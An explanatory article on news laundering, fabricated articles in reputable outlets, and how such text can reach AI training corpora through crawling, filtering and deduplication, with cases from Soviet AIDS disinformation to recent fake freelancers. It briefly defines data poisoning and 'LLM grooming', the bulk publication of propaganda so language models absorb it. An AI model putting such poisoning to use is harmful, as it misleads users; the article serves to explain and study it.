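# Fabricated news, reputable outlets and AI training data

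## What is news laundering, and how does a news article become training data?

News laundering is the practice of passing a false or planted story through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it carries the credibility of a better source. Intelligence services did this with newspapers decades before the web existed. The practice now also affects artificial intelligence, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a huge collection of text called a training corpus. Much of that text comes from the web, and some of it is news. A false story that appears in the corpus under a respected newspaper's name, or in dozens of copies, might end up in a model's answers. Whether it does depends on what happens to the article between its publication and the chatbot's reply.

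Suppose a consultant works for the losing bidder on a harbour bridge in the town of Port Ellery. He writes an article reporting that safety inspectors found cracks in the new bridge, though no inspection took place, and publishes it on a small trade website he runs. A reporter at the regional newspaper, short of time, rewrites the article, credits the finding to "inspectors" and leaves out the trade website. A news agency distributes a summary, forty websites print it unchanged, and a national paper writes its own version, adding that several outlets have reported the cracks. A reader who checks the story will now find more than forty reports. This is circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but all rest on one source.

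Some weeks later a web crawler copies many of these pages into a public archive. An AI company downloads the archive, cleans it and trains a model on what remains. Meanwhile the regional newspaper discovers its mistake and issues a retraction, which withdraws the article entirely, rather than a correction, which would amend it. The operators of most of the forty websites never notice. The following year somebody asks a chatbot whether the Ellery bridge is safe, and the chatbot replies that inspectors found cracks in it.

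### Fabrication, error, propaganda and laundering

The consultant's article is fabricated news because it has the form of a news report and its author knows he made up the facts. The everyday term is "fake news", but it has become too vague to be very useful. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* advises journalists to drop it, partly because audiences now connect it with established outlets such as CNN and the BBC. The usual replacements come from Claire Wardle and colleagues, whose definitions *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) restates. Disinformation is false and created to cause harm, misinformation is false but not created to cause harm, and malinformation has a basis in fact and is used to hurt someone. By these definitions, the bridge story is disinformation on the trade website and closer to misinformation in the regional newspaper, although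 the central sentence may be the same in both.

In an honest error, no one intends to deceive. If the reporter had misread a genuine inspection report, the newspaper would have printed the same falsehood. Zamith, in *Misinformation and Disinformation*, gives a journalist's misreading of a source's claim as a typical cause of such errors, and concedes that intent can be hard to establish. The printed text may not show whether anyone meant to deceive.

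Propaganda is text published to advance a cause or a government's line, and it can be accurate. If a ministry ordered every paper in the country to carry a truthful and flattering account of the bridge's opening, that would be propaganda without fabrication. It would also be state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, whether true or false. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state-coordinated media" for the material it traces into language models.

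Laundering has more to do with the route a story takes than with its content. In *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, a report for NATO's centre on strategic communications, Carrasco Rodríguez (2020) describes a network of intermediaries that gradually distorts false or deceitful information, obscures its source and makes it look legitimate. She borrows three phases from money laundering. In placement, someone first distorts the information and puts it into circulation. In layering, intermediaries alter it and spread it further. In integration, legitimate media or social media users accept it and it enters public debate. She told the Centre for Information Resilience, for its article *How the Kremlin launders disinformation around the globe*, that the raw material can be a real event taken out of context.

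She also distinguishes laundering from source magnification, an increase in the number of outlets carrying a story. Under her scheme, the forty verbatim copies of the agency text are only magnification because nobody changed the wording, though the effect on readers is much the same as that of laundering.

A planted story needs an author who intends to deceive, but the people who pass it on can act in good faith. Carrasco Rodríguez calls outlets "accidental actors" if they carry such material only occasionally and have no likely link to the campaign's organisers. Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, writes of "knowing conspirators or unwitting accomplices" and gives a Cold War example. In December 1972 three leading Indian newspapers reproduced a Soviet propaganda story from the Kuwaiti daily *Al Siyassa* about CIA plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi. Communist members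 of the Indian parliament then demanded an official investigation. *Al Siyassa* was considered moderate and had no known tie to Soviet intelligence. In the account Arjomand quotes, suspicion falls on a junior member of its staff rather than its editor.

Arjomand distinguishes laundering from "cloaking", in which a single organisation makes itself look legitimate. The consultant's trade website is a cloak. It can look like journalism, but it has no reputation, so he has to rely on the newspaper's. The limits of the term "laundering" are less clear. Arjomand places lazy rewriting of press releases on the same spectrum as coordinated disinformation, and notes that there is nowhere near an international consensus on where acceptable practice ends.

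The consultant wanted to mislead readers and gave no thought to language models, but other people target the models deliberately. Data poisoning means placing text in a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves, and LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it. A laundered story can end up in a corpus even when nobody is attempting either.

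### From web page to training corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. AI laboratories run their own crawlers, but many also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives its archive away. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, and the whole archive contains over 300 billion. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with 0.7 billion addresses the crawler had never visited before.

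Even at that size, a crawl captures only a sample of the web. The crawler follows site owners' instructions not to crawl, and it prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's link structure. A regional newspaper with many incoming links is therefore probably more likely to be captured than the consultant's website.

Few developers train on the raw archive. They use cleaned versions of it, several of which have become standard ingredients:

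| Corpus or pipeline | Maker and year | A model that used it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2019 | T5 |
| CCNet | Meta, 2019 | LLaMA |
| OSCAR | Inria and Sorbonne, 2019 | BLOOM |
| Pile-CC | EleutherAI, 2020 | Pythia |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | Falcon |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | OPEN-1B (an educational subset) |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the cleaning. It describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with their training data. The team began with 104 Common Crawl archives running to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents.

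The first step is text extraction, in which software removes the page's code and tries to keep the readable text. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), several well-known pipelines, including C4 and FineWeb, do not extract metadata such as the publication date. The date of the bridge story, and perhaps the newspaper's name, may then survive only if they appear in the text itself.

Quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, then decide which pages enter the corpus. The Olmo team blocked known spam and adult sites, dropped documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and kept only those in English. This removed 84.6 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion. None of these rules checks whether a document is true, and *CORTEX* lists factual accuracy among the things the C4 and DCLM pipelines do not assess.

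Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. Exact matching cut the Olmo collection to 12.8 billion documents. A second pass removed near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites with different headers and footers, keeping only the most recently crawled version in each group. This left 9.8 billion documents. A third pass cut repeated passages out of the remaining documents and brought the total to 9.7 billion. Perhaps one of the forty copies of the agency text would remain. The national paper's version would probably count as a separate document because it is worded differently.

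Mixing then determines how much of each kind of text the model will train on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, trained many small models on different blends to find the best one, and deliberately repeated some high-quality documents. A surviving copy of the bridge story could therefore be dropped at this stage, or the model could train on it several times. The final mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76 percent of them from Common Crawl. It drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start, though some of the documents removed were copies of ones that stayed.

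Smaller projects often inherit these decisions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for outside audit, takes web text from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two corpora derived from Common Crawl. Its developers relied on those corpora's existing quality filtering and did not remove the overlap between them, so an article in both corpora could appear twice in the training data.

The last step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Given the words "inspectors found cracks in the Ellery", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to raise the probability *p* of the token that actually followed. The penalty is −log *p*, whether or not the sentence is true. It is about 4.6 if the model gave "bridge" a probability of one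 in a hundred, and about 0.7 if the probability was one in two.

The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Developers then usually train it further on narrower material, such as questions and answers (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). They can also use continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on more text with the same prediction task. This lets a researcher add a chosen set of articles without paying to train a new model.

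### Closed corpora and open ones

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) sorts models by what their makers disclose. Makers of proprietary models release neither the weights nor the detailed composition of the training data. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machine, but its training data often remains private. Only a few projects release everything. The leading laboratories' best models are proprietary, so outsiders can't simply search their training data for the bridge story.

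The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that began to apply in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, as sources. It describes the sites that GPTBot visited only by broad type, such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", with no separate category for news.

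OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports finding 80 of them, and none for another 46 models that the lab thinks need one. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that when enforcement began in August 2026, no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Most direct evidence about what training corpora contain therefore comes from open corpora, and it applies to commercial models only to the extent that they use the same archives and clean them in similar ways.

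### Training, retrieval and four separate questions

A model's weights are shaped by the articles it was trained on, but they contain no list of those articles that anyone could look up. The training data also ends at a knowledge cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting it. Many chatbots get newer information through retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages in response to a question and gives their text to the model to use in its answer. The chatbot that warned about the Ellery bridge may have learned the story in training, or it may have retrieved one of the forty uncorrected copies. Researchers disagree about whether training or retrieval accounts for more of the false news that chatbots repeat. Retrieval is especially vulnerable when little reliable text exists on a topic, because unreliable pages then dominate the search results. Such a topic is called a data void,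 and a minor bridge in a small town could easily be one.

"The AI learned a fake story" can therefore mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The story is on the web. A live page or an archived copy settles this.
2. The story is in a training corpus. Someone has to search that corpus, and a hit in one corpus does not place the story in another.
3. A model has memorised the story, meaning that it can reproduce a passage nearly word for word. A researcher can supply the opening words and compare the continuation with the original.
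4. A model asserts the story as true. The test is an ordinary question, with retrieval switched off if the aim is to learn about training.

These do not always build on one another. A model could absorb the claim about cracks from several differently worded articles without being able to recite any of them. It could recite the newspaper's article on request but still answer a question about the bridge by saying that the newspaper withdrew the article. With retrieval switched on, it could present the story as fact without having trained on any of it.

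A single experiment will rarely cover all of this. Waight and colleagues ran six studies, starting with searches of open corpora, then pretraining experiments, then audits of commercial models. A search can show that a corpus contains the text, but it takes a training experiment to show that the text changes what a model does. The audits cover the systems people actually use, whose corpora only the companies can search.

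## How do fabricated stories get into reputable outlets?

The regional newspaper in the Port Ellery example could have stopped the false story by phoning the inspectors. In many real cases, too, nobody made the call that would have exposed the story, usually because an editor was busy and had some reason to trust whoever supplied the text. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list in the British news-industry publication Press Gazette, covers such failures from January 2023 to October 2026, but only those that involve artificial intelligence. Journalists invented stories long before 2023, and the best-known modern case did not involve AI.

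### A staff reporter who made up interviews

Claas Relotius, a prize-winning staff writer at the German news magazine Der Spiegel, resigned in December 2018 after admitting that some of his articles used interviews that never took place. Arab News reported that he had contributed to almost 60 articles since 2011, at first as a freelancer. He admitted fabricating all or part of at least 14 of them, according to iMediaEthics' *Der Spiegel reporter faked interviews, quotes, sources in at least 14 articles*.

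Few publications check facts as heavily as Der Spiegel, whose checking department employed 60 journalists, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*. But such departments look for inaccuracies, and a 2018 Bangor Daily News report explained that their work isn't designed to catch deliberate invention. Checkers often have no time to speak to a reporter's sources again. They can look up a town's population, but they have only the reporter's word for what a man said in his kitchen. Relotius won his prizes for reportage. In the Organization of News Ombudsmen's *The Relotius Scandal*, a member of the commission that investigated him notes that this genre depends more than others on observations that nobody else can verify. A colleague, Juan Moreno, eventually exposed Relotius.

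### A freelancer no editor had met

Relotius had colleagues, but many freelancers deal with an editor only by email, and some never meet anyone at the publications that print them.

In September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto online magazine The Local, asked freelancers for story ideas about the privatisation of health care. According to his account in the magazine, a writer calling herself Victoria Goldiee sent a promising pitch for an article on "membership medicine", in which patients pay for care by subscription. She said she had already interviewed several people, including the Toronto physician Danielle Martin, and she had an impressive list of published work. The editors decided to commission the article.

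When Hune-Brown looked more closely, he noticed that many of Goldiee's articles had appeared in New York magazines and British newspapers, though she was supposedly in Toronto. She had also done many interviews for a story no one had commissioned yet. He found no trace of her in the three Canadian publications she claimed to have written for, and Martin had never heard of her. When he asked for samples, she sent a link to a newsletter at The Walrus, whose staff said she didn't write it.

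Her byline had appeared on dozens of other articles since 2022, so Hune-Brown wrote to the people she had quoted and to the editors who had published her.

| Outlet and subject | What Hune-Brown found | What the outlet did |
|---|---|---|
| Outrider, climate memes | A professor said she had not spoken to any reporter about the research, and the article gave her the wrong discipline | Removed the article |
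| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, rural law firms | A professor denied the interview, and one lawyer appeared to be fictitious | Removed the article; the editor apologised and called the quotations probable fabrications |
| Dwell, home design | Two designers and an architect, or their representatives, said they had no contact with her | Retracted the article with a note |
| The Guardian, underground music in England | A first-person essay with no quotations to check, by someone who elsewhere placed herself in other countries | Removed the article |
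| PS, two articles | A former editor recalled heavy borrowing from other publications | Had already removed both |
| Vogue Philippines, an actor | The actor's publicist confirmed the interview | None needed |

Elaine Sutherland, the Scottish professor Goldiee misquoted, said the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". Joshua King, the journal's editor, said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected from the people quoted. An editor who checks only whether a quotation sounds right will not catch a convincing fabrication.

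Hune-Brown eventually got Goldiee on the phone. She told him that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin, and she hung up when he mentioned Sutherland. He still doesn't know who she is, though he believes she is a real person who lives in or comes from Nigeria. He also suspects, but could not prove, that a language model wrote much of her work. The denials are much better evidence than the prose style, and they would count against the articles whether a person or a language model wrote them.

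After his account appeared, other editors got in touch. The Local reported in a follow-up that one editor in the United States had been editing a Goldiee draft about squatting on public land when she searched the name again and found his article. Another had commissioned Goldiee that same week.

### Invoices, impersonators and borrowed trust

Wired's editors had a similar experience with a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, whose article they published on 7 May 2025. Editing had gone smoothly, and they became suspicious only when the writer could not supply the details their payment system required. Talking Biz News' *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* quotes the magazine's explanation, including that two AI-detection tools had rated the text as probably human. Wired later called the story an AI fabrication and admitted that it had skipped a proper fact-check and a senior edit. Press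 Gazette's reporting on Blanchard led Business Insider to investigate its own essays and remove 38 of them. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press discovered a fake columnist when an invoice arrived under a different name.

A real journalist's name on an article does not guarantee that the journalist wrote it either. Someone impersonated the British science journalist Caroline Williams and sold an article to Science magazine, whose editors dealt with the impostor only by email. They found out three months after publication, when they saw the real Williams warning others online. They plan to speak to new writers by phone or video, though their managing news editor concedes that this is "probably not a perfect system either". A highly suspect freelancer agreed to a video call when an editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, asked for one.

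Editors often trust a writer because another editor already has. Canadian outlets published "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, more than two dozen times before the Turkish news site Türkiye Today exposed him in *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026). His articles defended the Moroccan state and attacked its critics. Les Perreaux, editor of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, told Tobitt's publication that he had accepted Robson partly because other Canadian titles had printed him. He called this a "trust cascade", in which being published becomes a credential. It resembles news laundering, except that the writer gains credibility at each step and can then use it to sell any number of stories.

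An influence operation based in Iran exploited trust of this kind on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that the operators had used ChatGPT to revise articles and had placed almost 100 of them under seven invented names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of these invented writers, "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose column on the Iran war ran in a small Florida newspaper. The publisher did not check Hoskins because the column came from PeaceVoice, a think tank that regularly sent him material. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

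### Invented experts

A real reporter can unknowingly base an article on an expert who doesn't exist. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months, in outlets such as Forbes, Vice, Glamour and Tom's Guide. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign of her practice. Her online profiles all led back to Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits and presented her as its resident expert. Reporters could find her on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, and they may have assumed Qwoted had vetted her. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

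The usual motive is advertising. Mentions and links in well-known publications help a company's website rise in search results, and reporters quote an expert with a doctorate more readily than a shop. *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) examined 250 articles quoting experts in five British newspapers. In 24 cases the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. Nearly all the articles it highlighted came from public relations firms seeking links and brand mentions. One travel company admitted that its much-quoted travel writer was not a real person and described her as a "representative voice" for its staff. Alex Cassidy, whose agency helped with the research, blamed deadlines that discourage reporters from checking whether an expert is real.

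### Quotations from a chatbot

In other cases nobody set out to deceive. In April 2026 The New York Times printed a quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, attacked "turncoats" in parliament. He had not said it. An AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it against the speech. The paper corrected the article more than two weeks later. Ars Technica, a technology site, fired a reporter who had pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and then presented the chatbot's paraphrases as direct quotations from the blogger.

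Experience does not seem to offer much protection. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, published fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts on his newsletter. He said he had relied on AI summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted replies in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that they could not have been paraphrases, because there were no original words to paraphrase. (CJR is the Columbia Journalism Review.)

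When several organisations handle a text, each can assume that another has checked it. In May 2025, a summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer recommended books that do not exist. A freelancer had made it with AI for King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with ready-made pages, and the Sun-Times's editors did not review it before it ran. Errors can also get through when review is required. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, requires staff to check stories rewritten by AI, but CJR describes a line with an error that they missed. Someone later deleted the line, but the paper published no correction. McClatchy maintains that the article was factual and that an editor had removed an unclear attribution.

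### Promotion on news pages

A company can also pay to have a press release distributed to news websites, where it may look much like the articles around it even if none of the site's reporters worked on it. Sports Illustrated ran product reviews that its publisher had licensed from an outside firm, AdVon Commerce. In 2023 the technology site Futurism found one reviewer's portrait on a website that sells AI-generated headshots. AdVon said humans had written the reviews, while two of Futurism's sources said AI had. The publisher, which had relied on AdVon's assurances, conceded that some of the reviewers' names were false.

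Promotion is harder to recognise under a freelancer's byline. In *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, Waugh (2026) investigated four writers who had appeared in publications including Forbes, Entrepreneur and The Next Web. They had a history of writing favourably about new cryptocurrencies. A public relations agency for that industry featured two of them in case studies on its website, and several had promoted coins linked to the agency, one of which later collapsed. None of the publications Waugh contacted could verify the writers' credentials, and two sites, Hacker Noon and Information Age, removed the writers' articles. Paid promotion is a plausible explanation for the favourable stories, although a thin online profile does not prove that a writer is invented.

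### Why the cases don't give a rate

Press Gazette's cases show that fabricated material gets into well-known outlets, and they give a good picture of which checks people skipped. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because a case is listed only after somebody notices it, and that often depended on luck, such as an odd invoice or a warning from the person being impersonated. A fabricator who has matching bank details and quotes only people nobody can reach might never be listed.

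The figure of 24 in 250 is not a general rate either, because Waugh and Ponsford chose newspapers that had published fake experts before and searched for phrases such as "expert warns". They also removed one person from their list of questionable experts after her company responded. An audit at the technology site CNET came closer to a true rate because it covered all 77 articles written with one AI tool. It led to corrections on 41 of them. But the audit covered only one early tool at one site, and some of the errors were minor.

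Attempts to place fabricated stories seem to have multiplied. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid described "a blizzard" of AI-written pitches. That doesn't show how many end up in print, and a growing list of exposed cases could partly reflect editors becoming more suspicious.

### Why this matters for training data

A fabricated article in The Guardian has the same domain, layout and house style as any other Guardian article, so a program that assembles a training corpus cannot use these features to distinguish it. The outlet's staff may also have improved the article. The real Caroline Williams called the draft that her impersonator had sent to Science "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it publishable. This editing removed some of the faults that a quality filter might have penalised.

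The domain name is also only a rough guide to how much checking a page received. Some of the Hoskins articles appeared in a community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication. A filter that favours the entire domain would favour those posts as well as the edited pages.

A model could learn quite different things from such pages. The Outrider article wrongly identified a communications professor as a psychologist. The invented quotation attributed to Sutherland misrepresents what she did more than what she believes. Science had found no specific errors in its article when it removed it, although two of the quotations came from other writers' published stories.

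These investigations looked at what was on the web, and none shows that a particular article entered a training corpus. A crawler had more chances to collect a page that stayed up for three months than one that an editor removed within days, but taking an article down from one site does not remove copies elsewhere. The Florida newspaper took down the Hoskins column, but when Tobitt last updated her list, what appeared to be the same article was still on the website of another Florida newspaper, the Apalachicola Times.

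## Why does republication make a false story look confirmed?

When a second newspaper prints a story, a reader has good reason to believe it more if someone at that paper checked it. Often nobody did, so the second article adds another reputable name but no information about whether the story is true.

News laundering depends on this. A story moves from an obscure or friendly outlet through intermediaries to a trusted one, and the most damaging step is probably when it loses its attribution. Once a writer has left out where the story came from, or named a more respectable source, a trusted outlet can cite it without embarrassment. If all forty copies of the Port Ellery story had credited the losing bidder's consultant, few readers would have believed any of them.

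### The AIDS story, 1983 to 1987

In July 1983 the New Delhi daily Patriot printed an anonymous letter on its front page under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, blamed the disease on Pentagon experiments and named Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland. According to the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), the Soviets had set up Patriot for propaganda. The scholar Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), estimated that the letter was about 20 percent forgery and 80 percent fact. A reader who checked one of its details would probably have found it correct.

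The choice of an Indian paper had a practical purpose. Western journalists insist on a source, as Bailey explained in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987), and a foreign newspaper gave Soviet media one to quote. (Kathleen Bailey was then a deputy assistant secretary of state.)

The charge drew little attention for two years. On 30 October 1985 the Moscow weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated it and credited it to the "well-respected Indian newspaper Patriot". The writer, Valentin Zapevalov, did not mention that Patriot had only printed an anonymous letter, or that the letter was 27 months old. When an American diplomat asked Patriot's editor about it, the editor couldn't recall publishing anything of the kind.

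Few newspapers repeated the story, apart from pro-communist ones and small papers in poorer countries, because most large news organisations knew who controlled the Soviet press. The story got a better source on 26 October 1986, when London's Sunday Express interviewed Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist who argued that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the virus. Bailey reports that a major wire service picked the story up within hours and major newspapers in more than 30 countries published it within weeks. In *Information Nr. 2742* (1987), a telegram to Bulgarian State Security, the KGB wrote that the Sunday Express had acted independently and had given the story "additional credibility and authority".

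The State Department traced one line of copies onward from London.

| Date | Outlet | Where the outlet got the story |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1986 | Sunday Express, London | An interview with Segal |
| 14 November 1986 | Interview, a Spanish magazine | The Sunday Express |
| 1 February 1987 | Diario Popular, Argentina | Interview |
| About 7 February 1987 | TASS, the Soviet news agency | Diario Popular |
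| 7 February 1987 | Concord, Nigeria, and the Sudan News Agency | TASS |

TASS named Diario Popular as its source, so the Soviet story reached Nigerian readers with a Buenos Aires dateline. The Times of London had refuted Segal two weeks before the Spanish magazine repeated his claims. Diario Popular published a retraction on 7 February, the same day the Concord printed the story.

The State Department was not a neutral observer, but its account rests largely on dated newspaper articles that anyone could look up, and documents from Bulgarian archives later confirmed the campaign. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* describes the earliest of these documents, a September 1985 telegram in which the KGB assured its Bulgarian colleagues that the press of developing countries, "in particular India", had already cited facts about the Pentagon's involvement. The KGB was using the story's publication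 in Patriot to recommend it to its own allies. It probably planted the 1983 letter as well, though no known document proves it.

Segal's role is less clear. He always said that he had begun his research on his own initiative. An officer of the Stasi, the East German security service, claimed that the service had drawn him to it. About 90 percent of the files of the Stasi's foreign branch have disappeared, and historians who have worked through the surviving archives can't be certain whether Patriot and Segal were two sources or one.

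### A receipt from Cartier

The AIDS story took more than three years to reach a popular Western newspaper. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) traces a more recent fabrication that got from an unknown YouTube account to the Russian embassy in London in five days.

On 30 September 2023 the account posted its only video. In it a woman said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York, and that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there and insisted that the intern be fired. The video briefly showed a receipt. On 2 October NetAfrique, a news site in Burkina Faso, reported the story, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. None offered evidence except the video.

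Nigeria's The Nation listed its article among "sponsored content", which suggests somebody paid for it. Readers who came from a social media link would not have seen that label. On 4 and 5 October more than three dozen Russian outlets carried the story and named The Nation as the original source. The embassy posted a link to The Nation's article, and English-language users of X shared the story more than 20,000 times.

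Mainstream Western newsrooms did not fall for the story, and some were fact-checking it by 5 October. Linvill and Warren found it in only one apparently American outlet, DC Weekly, a website they think was built for laundering. The site listed seventeen writers, none of whom seems to be real, and by mid-November 2023 it had published more than 40,000 stories taken from other sites. From 20 September it added over a hundred articles a day that were apparently Fox News stories rewritten by a language model. One ended with a note that it mentioned no news networks or authors, "as per the provided instructions". The rewritten articles shared no wording with the originals, so a search for matching text would not have exposed them as copies.

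The Cartier story was almost certainly false. The Italian news site Open found that the supposed intern was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. The evidence about who ran the operation is more circumstantial. Linvill and Warren connect DC Weekly's web address to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia, and they consider links to the Russian government likely. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. He denies any tie to the Russian government and told NewsGuard (2026) that he had never heard of the network.

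That network is Storm-1516, a pro-Russian disinformation campaign that Linvill and Warren went on to study. Its operators still publish invented claims on imitation news sites and spread them through anonymous accounts on X. Defense One (2024) reported that by late 2024, groups that spread pro-Kremlin stories had shifted their attention from Ukraine's government to the Democratic presidential candidate. Linvill and Warren also found at least eleven other stories on DC Weekly from the second half of 2023 that had followed the same route as the Cartier story, each starting with a video of a supposed witness.

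### When the copy becomes the source

Circular reporting can happen without a plot, and it can run in both directions. The historian Douglas Selvage describes one such cycle in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. The KGB borrowed from conspiracy theories that already existed in the United States, and American conspiracy theorists then cited texts associated with the KGB, so each side could point to the other as support.

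Circular reporting through Wikipedia is called citogenesis. An unsourced claim enters a Wikipedia article, a newspaper repeats it, and someone then cites the newspaper in the article as the claim's source. In February 2009, on the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was officially nominated as a German minister, a prankster added "Wilhelm" to his long name on Wikipedia. Bild, a mass-circulation daily, printed the extra name, according to *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* in The Local (the European news site, not the Toronto magazine that exposed Victoria Goldiee). Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes how someone removed "Wilhelm" from Wikipedia and someone else restored it, citing a press report that had taken the name from Wikipedia.

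A better-documented hoax the following month almost came full circle. Shane Fitzgerald, a student at University College Dublin, wanted to show that journalists use Wikipedia as a primary source. When the French composer Maurice Jarre died, Fitzgerald added to his Wikipedia entry an invented quotation in which Jarre called his life "one long soundtrack". Wikipedia's editors deleted the unsourced quotation twice on 30 March, once after six minutes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009). The third time it was added, it stayed up for about 25 hours.

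The Guardian's obituary of 31 March opened and closed with Jarre's supposed words. The Register (2009) reported that they had also appeared in The Independent, on the website of BBC Music Magazine and in Indian and Australian newspapers. Most of the papers did not know the quotation was fake until Fitzgerald told them. The Guardian published a correction, but other publications altered their online obituaries without saying so, and a few were still using the quotation weeks later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. If Fitzgerald had kept quiet, a Wikipedia editor who wanted a source for the deleted quotation could have cited any of several national newspapers.

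Many people who write about disinformation make the same mistake when they call the AIDS campaign "Operation Infektion". Selvage and his co-author Christopher Nehring did not find that name anywhere in the Bulgarian or East German files on the campaign. The Stasi's codename was "Denver". "Infektion" seems to come from one former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. When the two historians searched Google in October 2019 for the wrong name together with "AIDS" and "KGB", they got 86,700 results. Linvill and Warren also use "Infektion" in their title, though they note that "Denver" is more accurate.

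### What three reports are worth

On a visit to Africa in November 1986, Bailey met a government official who believed that the United States had created AIDS. He asked her why the story would "be in so many newspapers if it were not true". His reasoning would have been sound if each newspaper had checked the story independently.

A little probability theory shows how much depends on that condition. Bayes' rule says that the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

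odds after = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Suppose a reader initially gives the Port Ellery cracks a 5 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19, and a newspaper is five times as likely to report cracks if they exist as if they don't (a likelihood ratio of 5). One report moves the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of 5/24, or about 21 percent. Three independent reports multiply the original odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes them 125 to 19, a probability of 125/144, or about 87 percent.

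Reports are independent if, given the actual state of the bridge, one newspaper's decision to report cracks doesn't affect the chance that another does. If the second and third newspapers copy the first, they will print the story whether or not the cracks exist. Their reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 and the probability remains about 21 percent.

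Even 21 percent can be too high if the story was laundered. The consultant would have published his article whatever the state of the bridge, so the article also has a likelihood ratio of 1. If every later report rests on his article and nobody checked it, the reader's estimate should stay at 5 percent. Actual cases often fall in between. An editor who phones the inspectors before rewriting the story adds some independent evidence, even if the editor got the idea from a rival.

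A reader who sees only the finished articles can't tell whether they were reported independently. Three reporters who investigated separately would produce differently worded articles that don't mention one another, but three who rewrote the same agency text without naming the agency would produce much the same thing. A record of who contacted whom would settle the matter, but newspapers don't print one.

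A shared mistake sometimes reveals copying, as "Wilhelm" did. The Wilson Center's historians suggest using "Fort Detrick" similarly, to trace KGB influence on later AIDS conspiracy theories. But this works only for someone who already knows that the detail is false or where it came from.

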